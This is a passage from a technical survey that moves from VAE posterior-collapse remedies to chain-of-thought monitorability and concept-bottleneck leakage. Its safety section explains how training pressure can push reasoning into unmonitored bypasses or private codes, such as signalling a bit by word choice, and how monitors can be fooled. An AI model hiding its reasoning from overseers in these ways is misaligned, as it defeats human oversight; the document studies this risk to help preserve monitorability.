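For two steps and α = 0.8, the formula gives 0.51 nats, the same as the encoder's gap in the bits-back example. Leaving the code unused removed that gap in an ordinary VAE, but it can't here, because the true posterior of an unused code is the prior, which the encoder can't match either.

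The method reduced likelihood only slightly. On CIFAR-10 the model scored 2.85 bits per dimension, compared with 2.83 for the same decoder without a code, and on a large news corpus it scored 3.61 nats per token, compared with 3.55. Tuning was easier than with the alternatives. Razavi and colleagues report that under KL annealing the code collapsed as soon as β approached 1, and that many attempts to reach a chosen rate by adjusting β ended in collapse or a very large KL term. The method depends on the choice of prior. A simpler variant, which keeps a standard normal prior and restricts the encoder's means and variances, scored 3.08 bits per dimension, compared with 3.02 for the correlated version at the same target.

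### GECO: a tolerance on the error

Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, set a limit on the reconstruction error and let training find the price. Their algorithm, GECO, minimises the rate while keeping the average squared error at or below κ²:

R + w(E‖x − x̂‖² − κ²)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and w is a multiplier that plays the part of 1/β. Each training step has three parts:

1. The networks encode and decode a batch, and the algorithm updates a moving average of how far the squared error lies above or below κ².
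2. Both networks take a gradient step on the loss.
3. The algorithm multiplies w by the exponential of a small multiple of that average.

While the error is above the tolerance, w grows and the penalty on information has less effect. Once the error is within the tolerance, w shrinks and the penalty reduces the amount of information in the code.

De Boom, Wauthier and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization*, acknowledge that choosing a tolerance may look no easier than choosing β, but argue that anyone can see a tolerance's effect in the reconstructions. They used GECO to decide how many latent coordinates a model could switch off during training, and looser tolerances let them remove more coordinates.

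A limit on error can guarantee more than a minimum KL term does. Suppose the data are Gaussian with a variance of 4. With an empty code, the best reconstruction is always the mean, and the expected squared error is 4. A tolerance of 1 requires at least ½ ln 4, or 0.69 nats, of mutual information. This assumes that the decoder has no other source of information. Rezende and Viola consider only decoders that predict each pixel independently given the code, to exclude decoders that ignore it. A text decoder that also receives the preceding words could meet many tolerances with an empty code. The tolerance would have to be lower than any error the decoder can reach without the code, and finding that level requires first training a decoder without one.

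Rezende and Viola trained a model on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary ELBO, then used its reconstruction error as the tolerance for a second run with GECO. The second run reached the same error with a lower KL term. With the looser tolerances they used elsewhere, GECO always had a worse reconstruction likelihood than ELBO training but a much lower rate.

GECO doesn't remove the jumps described in the previous section. In a small simulation, Rezende and Viola found that the error changed suddenly at certain values of β, as neighbouring clusters merged. If the tolerance falls inside such a jump, no single weight gives that error, and w could swing back and forth across the jump, though the training run they plot doesn't show this.

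### Batch-normalised encoders: means that must spread out

Zhu and colleagues start from the KL formula for one coordinate, ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). The part that contains σ is never negative, so the average KL term is at least half the average of μ². They control that average with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's outputs across each batch of examples. For each coordinate, the method subtracts the batch mean from μ, divides by the batch standard deviation, multiplies by a fixed number γ and adds a learned shift b. With n coordinates and the same shift in each,

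average KL ≥ n(γ² + b²)/2

For 32 coordinates and γ = 0.6, the bound is at least 5.8 nats. On Yahoo, the KL term was 6.2 and the test loss was 326.7. Aggressive encoder updates reached the same loss, but by Zhu and colleagues' timing they took 2.8 times as long as ordinary training, while batch normalisation took only 4% longer.

Someone still has to choose γ, and a value of 0.7 raised the loss on Yahoo to 327.4. The bound also needs a fixed prior. In a dialogue model with a trained prior, Zhu and colleagues normalised the means of both the encoder and the prior, but the KL value always ended up small. They had to add a second KL term that ties the prior to a fixed Gaussian.

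### A positive rate without information

Giving the encoder a fixed variance that differs from the prior's is the simplest way to guarantee a positive rate, and Razavi and colleagues mention it in passing. If the prior is a standard normal and the encoder has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for every input, the KL term is 0.32 nats. All of it comes from the mismatch with the prior, as with the constant message in the first section.

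Such a floor can still help. Let the means vary across inputs, following a normal distribution with variance v. The rate rises by v/2, and the code now carries ½ ln(1 + 4v) nats of information. The first 0.32 nats of the rate are there whatever the model does, so at v = 0.75 the code carries 0.69 nats of information while adding only 0.375 nats to the rate. Each further nat of information adds to the rate at 0.25 nats when v is zero, rising to 1 at v = 0.75, much like the convex penalties of the previous section. That makes the code worth using if the decoder responds to it, but nothing forces the decoder to respond.

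The correlated prior leaves the same loophole. In the derivation of its bound, the KL term is smallest when every mean is zero for every input, so a model whose KL term is exactly δ transmits no information.

Razavi and colleagues also provide a way to measure the mismatch. Alongside each model, they trained a second prior to imitate the overall distribution of codes, without letting it influence the encoder or decoder. Replacing the first prior with the second can't change the information in the code, so any drop in the rate must come from mismatch. In their main CIFAR-10 model, the rate fell by about 30 bits per image, more than half. In a test with a committed rate of 667 bits per image, it fell from 0.22 to 0.02 bits per dimension, or from roughly 680 bits to 60. This means about nine-tenths of the committed rate had nothing to do with the image.

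The table shows Zhu and colleagues' comparison on Yahoo, without pretrained encoders. A coordinate counts as active if the variance of its mean across texts is above 0.01.

| Method | Test cost | KL term | Estimated mutual information | Active coordinates, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Fixed penalty weight of 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Free bits, threshold 4 | 331.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3 |
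| Free bits, threshold 5 | 330.6 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3 |
| δ-VAE, 0.1 nats per coordinate | 330.7 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Batch normalisation, γ = 0.6 | 326.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 32 |
| Batch normalisation, γ = 0.7 | 327.4 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 32 |

The δ-VAE's rate is exactly 32 times 0.1, but its code carries no information. Raising the free-bits threshold from 4 to 5 increased the KL term but nearly halved the estimated information.

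Batch normalisation did best here because it rules out a constant mean, but its floor on the KL term doesn't fix the amount of information. For example, when γ is 0.6 and the encoder's standard deviation is 1, the code carries 4.9 nats if the 32 means follow independent Gaussian features of the text, but 1.3 nats if all 32 repeat a single feature, even though the KL term is 5.8 nats in both cases.

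### Information the decoder leaves unused

A code can also carry information that the decoder does not use, such as whether a digit is odd or even. Under the ordinary ELBO, training tends to remove this information because it adds to the rate. With a floor on the rate, removing information below the threshold no longer lowers the loss, so the unused information can remain.

A quota in nats also doesn't control what the information is about. A sentence's code can fill the quota by recording the number of words instead of the topic. Razavi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to name the object in an image from the image's code. Accuracy generally rose with the rate, reaching 68% at 92 bits per image, but models with better likelihoods did not necessarily have more useful codes.

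### Checks that tell these cases apart

Researchers can estimate the mutual information by subtracting the mismatch with the prior from the rate. To measure the mismatch, they approximate the overall distribution of codes by averaging the encoder's output over many inputs. With this estimate, they can tell when the rate is entirely mismatch, but not whether the decoder uses the code.

Counting active coordinates takes less compute than estimating the information, but it is a cruder measure. A coordinate usually counts as active if its mean has a variance of at least 0.01, but at that variance it carries only 0.005 nats if the encoder's noise has a standard deviation of 1. On Yelp, free bits with a threshold of 5 kept all 32 coordinates active, with an estimated 1.3 nats of information. On Yahoo, with a threshold of 4, only three coordinates were active, but the estimate was 3.8 nats.

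Swapping the codes of different inputs tests whether the decoder uses what distinguishes them. The decoder predicts one input using another input's code, while everything else it sees, including any preceding words, stays the same. If the loss doesn't rise on average over many pairs, the decoder isn't using the differences between the codes. If it does rise, the changes in the output give some idea of what the code controls.

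| State of the channel | Rate | Mutual information | Effect of swapping codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant code that differs from the prior | Positive | Zero | None |
| Informative code that the decoder ignores | Positive | Positive | None |
| Code with unintended content | Positive | Positive | Loss rises, but the intended feature stays the same |
| Code with the intended content | Positive | Positive | Loss rises and the intended feature changes |

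Researchers often check what a code contains by training a classifier on the encoder's means, but this can mislead. Zhu and colleagues used this method to predict sentiment on a small set of Yelp reviews. With 10,000 labels, the ordinary VAE reached 94.5% accuracy and the VAE with batch normalisation reached 95.4%, although the ordinary VAE's code had been empty in their language-modelling test on Yelp. This is probably because a classifier can magnify differences between means that are far smaller than the noise, whereas the decoder receives only the noisy sample. With 100 labels the gap was much wider, at 66.1% for the ordinary VAE and 88.8% with batch normalisation. Training the classifier on samples would be a fairer test.

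### Can a learned prior replace the floor?

In *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) argue that their setting doesn't need a floor. A joint-embedding predictive architecture hides part of an image and predicts a learned summary of the hidden part from a summary of the visible part. Their version, S-JEPA, adds a random code z of 128 numbers. During training, an encoder computes z from both parts. A prior learns to predict z from the visible part alone and supplies it after training.

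They give two reasons for leaving out free bits. The first is that the predictor also sees the visible part, so forcing more information into z than is useful for prediction would add noise. The second is a contrast with ordinary VAEs, where they say keeping coordinates active necessarily improves reconstruction. The δ-VAE in the table contradicts this second claim, because its rate is positive but its latent carries no information. Text decoders, like the predictor, also have a source of information besides z. The point about noise is still reasonable for any model with a strong bypass around z.

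The other reason is that a learned prior can move towards the encoder's outputs, which lowers the KL term without removing information from the code. Suppose a street scene leaves two equally likely possibilities for the hidden part, a fire hydrant or a pedestrian. The ideal prior is the average of the encoder's distributions for the two. A code that tells them apart then has a KL term of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it information. A fixed prior would usually make the KL term larger because it wouldn't match that average.

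This removes an excess penalty, but the information itself is still penalized. An empty code still has a KL term of zero under a learned prior, so collapse remains possible. The dialogue experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that a trainable prior can make a small KL value easier to reach. Giakoumoglou and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian prior only approximates the ideal mixture.

In their tests on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, a classifier on the image features was 63.9% accurate without a floor. Accuracy fell to 63.4% with a floor of 0.001 nats per coordinate, 61.7% with 0.01 and 52.5% with 0.1, then rose to 57.7% with 0.5. A second measure of accuracy improved slightly at the smallest floor and fell at the others. These results support leaving the floor out of this system, but they measure the quality of the image features, not how much information z carries about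 the hidden part.

Other remedies may also be keeping z in use. S-JEPA weights the penalty at only 0.01 relative to the squared error and raises that weight from zero over the first 30% of training. Without this annealing, accuracy dropped to 54.9%.

The predictor does respond to z. Giakoumoglou and colleagues drew five codes from the prior for the same visible part and turned each prediction into an image, keeping the image generator's noise fixed. The results differed about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in predictable ones such as sky or grass. Because these codes came from the prior, the test doesn't show whether the encoder's code identifies what was actually hidden. One could test that by swapping the encoder's codes between images with similar visible parts and measuring how much the prediction error rises.

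## What do these results predict for safety measures that limit a channel?

A person can check a channel only if it carries little enough to read and is in a form the person understands. Safety researchers therefore value narrow, legible channels, above all the chain of thought. Someone overseeing an AI agent may find a plan to cheat in its written reasoning, but would learn nothing from thousands of numbers inside the network. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

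### The safety case for written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's dangerous plans to appear in its written reasoning. On hard tasks, the model may need to write its reasoning down to succeed. On easier tasks, it may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to. The first reason gives more assurance, because training can change a tendency.

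The argument from necessity depends on how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Each token passes up through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so information moves up the stack and forward through the text. It gets from the top back to the bottom only when the model writes a token and reads it in again. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the text at some point.

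That puts some of the reasoning in the text, though not necessarily the part a monitor needs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separately measures legibility, which is whether a human can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to produce the same output. An empty channel or a bypass reduces coverage, and a private code reduces legibility.

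### How much a token can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. The scenario *AI 2027* compares this with the residual stream, the vector of thousands of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. With 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, that vector could nominally hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors instead of words) explains that the model loses information in two steps, first reducing the vector to a probability for each token and then drawing one token from those probabilities.

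Both figures are upper limits. A token carries 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 tokens are equally likely, and in fluent text a few candidates usually have most of the probability. If four are equally likely, the token carries at most 2 bits. Vectors also seem to carry much less than their nominal capacity. *Reflections on Neuralese* discusses an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which vectors replaced words as the reasoning steps. The model needed a third to a tenth as many steps for roughly the same performance, although each vector has 768 numbers.

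The comparison also leaves out attention, which lets the model use the vectors computed for earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The text is a narrow channel only for information returning from the top layer to the bottom one. Every transformer can therefore bypass its written reasoning, but only for a limited number of successive computation steps.

Early proposals for keeping hidden messages out of written reasoning included narrowing the channel further, randomly deleting parts of the text and having another model reword it. Random deletion lowers capacity without favouring plain English over a hidden code. If a fifth of the tokens are deleted and the reader can see the gaps, the channel can still deliver up to 13.3 bits per token, and a code with some repetition would survive. Rewording is more selective, since a good paraphrase keeps the ordinary meaning but changes the choice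 of words, which could hide a code.

### Two routes for four bits

An invented example, not taken from any of these papers, shows how a price on the readable channel can move information elsewhere. Suppose a task needs 4 bits, and each missing bit adds 1 to the loss. A bit can travel through a watched channel at a price of β or through a bypass at a cost of 0.5. Nobody has to write the bypass cost into the loss. It could stand for accuracy lost on other work when the network uses its layers for this task. With w bits in the watched channel and b in the bypass, training minimises

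(4 − w − b) + βw + 0.5b

Sending all 4 bits through the watched channel gives a loss of 1.6 at β = 0.4 and 2.4 at β = 0.6. Sending them all through the bypass gives a loss of 2.0 in both cases. The best solution therefore uses only the watched channel at β = 0.4 and only the bypass at β = 0.6. The model does the task perfectly at both settings, so measuring accuracy would not reveal that the watched channel is empty at β = 0.6.

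Without the bypass, the watched channel would stay full until β reached 1. Beyond that point the model would fail the task, and the developers would notice. With the bypass, the channel empties at half that value of β, with no task failure to alert them.

A penalty that rises with each bit leads to a mixed solution. For example, the penalty could be 0.2 for the first bit through the bypass, 0.4 for the second, 0.6 for the third and 0.8 for the fourth, which also adds up to 2.0.

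| β | Bits in the watched channel, constant bypass cost | Bits in the watched channel, rising bypass cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Making the penalty on the watched channel steeper has a similar effect. With a penalty of 0.125w² and a constant bypass cost of 0.5 per bit, the best split is two bits through each channel. A mixed solution is not necessarily safer, because the reader sees two bits of real reasoning and may mistake them for all of it.

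The example assumes that training finds the easiest route. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove a small result of this kind for parity problems, which ask whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In a model with a single attention layer, attention settles on the intermediate tokens that offer the "easiest path" to the next one. The theorem supports the assumption only loosely, because it is about which intermediate tokens a small model reads, not about a penalised channel competing with a bypass.

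### Prediction 1: a penalised channel empties if the model can do the task without it

A model stops using a penalized channel if bypassing it hurts the training objective less per bit than the penalty does. A model adding 7 and 5 needs no written steps, so a small penalty should be enough to remove them. If a problem takes more successive steps than the model's layers can perform alone, the written steps should stay informative until the penalty outweighs the benefit of solving the problem.

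Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports evidence for the condition from eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out their reasoning when a hint required real computation. These tests compared tasks rather than penalties, so they support only half of the prediction. The other half would be wrong if text that a model didn't need stayed informative after long training under a strong penalty.

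### Prediction 2: the switch is abrupt where returns are linear

Here every bit must bring the same benefit, and the penalty per bit must be constant on each route. The switch can be hard to see in averages over many tasks. Suppose the penalty per bit on the bypass varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The watched channel is then empty on 30% of tasks at β = 0.3 and on 60% at β = 0.6. Average use of the channel falls in a straight line as β rises, although each task switches all at once. A fair test would follow individual tasks over closely spaced penalty weights.

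Lowering β again may not refill the channel. Empty channels in VAEs tended to stay empty, and a model that has stopped using its written reasoning may not start using it again.

### Prediction 3: fixing the amount does not fix the meaning when sender and receiver train together

Because mutual information doesn't depend on which message stands for which meaning, no penalty, floor or exact target for the rate can steer training toward the matching a human reader knows. With 4 bits, there are 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways to match 16 messages with 16 meanings.

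In a chain of thought, the same network writes and reads the message, so it can adopt a new convention without anyone else's agreement. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models drifted away from legible English when training rewarded only outcomes. The prediction doesn't require every model to drift this way, only that training can move the model away from its starting convention and that nothing else in the objective keeps the meaning fixed.

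### Prediction 4: stronger models have cheaper bypasses

Suppose a better model reduces the loss from bypassing the watched channel in the example from 0.5 to 0.1. A penalty weight of 0.2, which used to leave the channel full, would then empty it. A penalty weight that was harmless in one generation of models may therefore be harmful in the next.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that monitorability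 depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that base models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) also reason better without written steps. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues from a wider collection of evidence that better text prediction consistently brings this ability.

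The cause of Astra's improvement is disputed. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater capability, not to the model's recurrent design, which runs information through some layers more than once. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, say the cause is unclear but consider greater depth a plausible contributor. Either cause would make the bypass easier. Developers could avoid the effect of depth by choosing a shallower architecture, but an effect of better text prediction would return with each improved base model.

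These results only show what models can do without text. When text is available, a model that could work silently may still write out all its reasoning if nothing penalises it. A stronger model could also need written reasoning again for harder tasks, so the prediction applies to a given task, not to everything the model does.

### Prediction 5: limits hold better with closed bypasses and an independent reader left out of training

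Closing a bypass makes it harder to use, so the watched channel can remain in use under a larger penalty. A transformer's bypass can't be closed completely, but *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much successive computation it allows by counting the basic operations on the longest path between two readable points. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound is 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion, so it grows only about 2.6 times while the number of parameters grows 27 times.

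Letting a model reason in vectors changes the depth far more. Sheffield and colleagues' rule multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps, so a thousand steps in the smallest Gemma model would raise the bound from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a lasting memory in an unreadable format removes the bound, because its contents could depend on any amount of earlier computation.

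OpenAI reportedly limits Astra's use of recurrence to keep the written reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that looping 32 layers twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 ordinary layers. But *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that some designs let an early loop at one token read results stored by a late loop at a previous token. Information can then return to an earlier stage without becoming text, so the unreadable path can grow with the number of tokens even if each token gets only two loops.

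Sheffield and colleagues also propose conditions for treating text as a readable bottleneck:

- The model starts from pretraining on material that humans can understand.
- The channel carries only tokens whose meanings come from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with a defined meaning.
- Developers don't modify the model to use the tokens for some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its activations.
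- Training doesn't send gradients back through the text.

Text can meet all four conditions and still become illegible, because the definition deliberately permits ordinary reinforcement learning, even with aggressive length penalties. The conditions rule out certain bypasses and unusual codes, but someone still has to test whether the text is legible.

That test needs a reader that training hasn't affected, because one trained along with the model could learn its private code. A fixed reader can also cause problems if its alarms lower the model's reward, because training then reinforces anything that avoids an alarm, whether better behaviour or less revealing text. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this pressure as one way to lose monitorability, along with accidentally letting the grader see the reasoning and using the same model to write both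 the reasoning and the graded answer.

A monitor can still influence training when it is kept out of the reward. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers may use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. Over several training runs, this could select for reasoning that the monitor misses. A second reader that played no part in those decisions would better test whether this has happened.

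### Where the analogy may break

A VAE's encoder and decoder usually start with random weights and no shared meanings. A language model starts from pretraining on human text, so its written reasoning is already informative and readable to people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, but warn that much more reasoning training could change this. Starting from pretraining may therefore delay the outcomes in predictions 1 and 3 without changing which solution is best under the penalty.

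Reinforcement learning also searches differently from VAE training, which passes gradients back through the VAE's code. A model writes its reasoning by sampling discrete tokens, and no gradient passes back through them. Reinforcement learning instead raises the probability of sampled texts that scored well. Sheffield and colleagues argue that this search stays mostly within the kinds of text the model learned in pretraining.

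Training can reinforce a private code only after the model has sampled it. If a code needs five unusual tokens, each with a 1% chance, it appears in one sample out of 10 billion. The model is much more likely to leave out a sentence by chance. Reinforcement learning may therefore empty a channel long before it finds a code, though a code that can develop in small steps would be easier to reach. A short run may do neither, especially if the difference in penalty is small compared with the variation in reward between right and wrong answers.

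The analogy should be closest for latent reasoning steps, because gradients can pass through them and their vectors have no ordinary meaning to preserve. Text trained to describe a model's activations falls somewhere between latent steps and written reasoning. The model that writes it learned its words in pretraining, but heavy optimisation to pack more information into the text can change how it uses them.

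Discrete tokens may have an advantage that the two-route example leaves out. *The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* argues that a fixed vocabulary removes small errors and makes large ones easier to identify and correct, while errors in continuous vectors are harder to separate from the message. If so, long calculations through a continuous bypass would be harder than a count of bits suggests. Discrete tokens can still carry private codes, though. For example, a model can send one bit by choosing between "so" and "thus" without changing the apparent argument.

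Many penalties on written reasoning don't measure information. A length penalty counts tokens, but one token chosen from 16 can carry the same 4 bits as four yes-or-no answers, so the penalty can make text denser without reducing the information it carries. A penalty on phrases that a monitor flags may leave both length and information unchanged. The theory predicts that these penalties will reduce whatever they count, but will reduce information only if the two are linked.

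Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, directly reward reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, even though the training used no monitor. The reward doesn't favour plain English, so the models' existing tendency to reason in plain English probably helped keep the added information readable.

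## Do restricted layers and latent reasoning steps inside a network carry what they should?

The predictions in the previous section depend on whether information has another route to the output and whether the task needs the channel. Experiments on concept bottleneck models, latent reasoning and reward models cover most combinations of these two conditions.

### Concept scores that carry more than the concept

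A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. The first network takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores a fixed list of concepts, such as "black wings". The second network, the label predictor, receives only those scores and predicts the species. People can read the scores, and an expert can overwrite a wrong one so that the label predictor uses the corrected value.

Joint training of the two networks minimises

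label loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much concept accuracy matters. Nothing in this loss limits information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that it requires each score to predict its concept but lets the score hold anything else as well. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire input.

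Suppose a bird has black wings and belongs to one of two equally likely species. The first network could output 0.99 for one species and 0.90 for the other. Both scores round to "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect. Using two scores raises the average concept loss by 0.048 nats compared with always outputting 0.99, but it gives the label predictor up to 0.69 nats of information about the species. This leak lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 14. Scores of 0.99 and 0.98 would add only 0.005 nats to the concept loss, so λ would have to be above about 136 to discourage the leak.

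*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in a small artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if either concept is. At λ = 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the second concept and the label. At λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's. Yet the model trained at λ = 1 had almost the same concept accuracy as a model with no leakage.

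The extra content can be unrelated to the concept's name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

### Measuring the leak

Parisini and colleagues compare what the score reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals. For concept i, with true value c, predicted score ĉ and label y, their concepts-task leakage is

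CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y))

If the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the true concept matches it 75% of the time, the concept carries 0.19 bits of information about the label. A score that fully determines the label carries 1 bit, so the leakage is the difference, 0.81. A second measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

A model can leak a large amount of information and still have high ordinary accuracy. On a set of computer-drawn shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained one model at λ = 0.1 and another at λ = 0.01, and both had perfect accuracy on concepts and labels. They then replaced every concept score with its true value. The first model did as well as a label predictor trained on true values, but the second fell 67 percentage points short because its label predictor had learned to use the extra signal, which the replacement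 removed. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

Both measures can miss leakage because they look at scores singly or in pairs. Two scores could encode a bit of the label in whether their small deviations match. Each deviation alone would be independent of the label and of the other deviation, so both measures would read zero. Only a nonlinear label predictor could decode that bit. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* tests the scores jointly. It trains one linear classifier on the predicted scores and another on the true concepts, and counts any advantage of the first as leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also uses trained classifiers to estimate the extra information, and finds that the choice of classifier affects how stable the measurement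 is.

A low leakage score can also mean that the model doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based design. The energy-based model scored lower because it predicts the label from the image instead of from the concepts.

### Ways to reduce leakage

The most reliable method is to train the two networks separately and round the scores to 0 or 1. The label predictor then never receives a fractional score, and its training can't influence the first network. But accuracy falls when the list of concepts is incomplete. On CUB, a dataset of photos of 200 bird species, Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts. A label predictor given the true values of the remaining concepts was 84% accurate, compared with 100% when given the full list.

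Raising λ helps less. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and at λ above about 10 the models often learned the labels poorly. An incomplete list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. A label predictor too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the first network did part of the label predictor's work and passed on the result inside the scores.

Almudévar and colleagues add a real information penalty. For each concept, their loss includes

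γ × D_KL(p(zᵢ|x) ‖ q(zᵢ|cᵢ))

where zᵢ is the code for the concept. This resembles the KL term of a VAE, except that the reference distribution now depends on the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept it is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". A code that matches it has a KL term of zero and still reveals the concept almost perfectly, so the penalty applies only to whatever else the code carries. If the network shifts the centre to 3.5 for one species and 2.5 for another, the KL term is 0.125 nats and the code carries about 0.11 nats about the species.

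This penalty distinguishes wanted from unwanted content, which a penalty on the total amount can't do. But it needs a label for the wanted content in every training example, and a leak can still lower the total loss if it improves prediction by more than it adds to the penalty. In the bird example, if the label predictor has no other way to tell the species apart, that leak lowers the total loss whenever γ is below about 0.9.

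*Concept Flow Models* (2026) changes the architecture instead, arranging the concepts in a decision tree, which makes leakage harder but doesn't rule it out. In a flat bottleneck, if an image embedding has d dimensions and separates the classes linearly, roughly d meaningless random directions preserve that separation. High accuracy with many concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts matter. In a tree with m decision points, each point needs its own d random directions, so meaningless concepts can match the original accuracy only if there are m times as many.

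### The case for letting some information through

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will therefore be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information is separate from the part of the code that an expert overwrites, so that corrections still work.

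To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss, computed after replacing every concept score with its true value, so the label predictor has to give good answers when someone corrects the concepts. The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts and a hybrid model that had 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the concept scores. The hybrid was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections improved the hybrid's answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 2.0 when the hybrid was trained without the extra loss.

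In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the extra loss but no concept loss. The neurons chosen for intervention came to track their concepts, with an average AUC of 81% (50% is chance). Training overwrote those neurons with true concept values, so the network could predict the label more easily by encoding the concepts there in the same way.

The results make a good case that leakage and useful corrections are compatible. They are less reassuring for someone who wants to check the model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But a model with rounded scores makes predictions that depend only on the concepts it displays, even if those concepts don't fully explain the true label. The hybrid model's predictions also depend on 500 numbers that nobody can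 read.

### Latent visual reasoning that ignores its own steps

In latent reasoning, a model takes the hidden state it would normally turn into a word and feeds that vector back in as the next input. Several recent models do this to answer questions about images. The vectors, called latent tokens, are meant to hold a kind of mental picture.

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods: LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. Each learns from examples that include a helper image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the original picture. An image encoder, or in some methods a teacher model, turns the helper image into target vectors called oracle latents. Training rewards the model for predicting the answer and for producing latent tokens close to the oracle latents.

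If a model uses its latent tokens, replacing them should change its answers. Viveiros and colleagues replaced these tokens with vectors from an unrelated image, random noise and zeros, and also skipped the latent steps. On two benchmarks of visual detail and spatial reasoning, every model's accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of its original value under at least one of these replacements. On VisCoT, a dataset that three of the methods had trained on, LVR was 73% accurate with its own latent tokens and 78% without any.

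Some replacements did hurt performance. Replacing the latent tokens with zeros lowered the VisCoT score of one version of Monet from 76% to 41%, though skipping the latent steps gave 78%. An input unlike the training data can disrupt a network even if the network didn't need the original input, so a single damaging replacement is weak evidence that the network uses its latent tokens. The models also directed some attention to these tokens (about 4% in LVR), but that is no better evidence of use.

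The models barely improved even with oracle latents, so poor latent tokens are probably not the explanation. Viveiros and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. A crop shows only what the model can already see in the full image, so the model can bypass the latents and use the image directly. To check this, they trained a version of LanteRn with meaningless placeholders instead of latents, and it matched the original at 79%.

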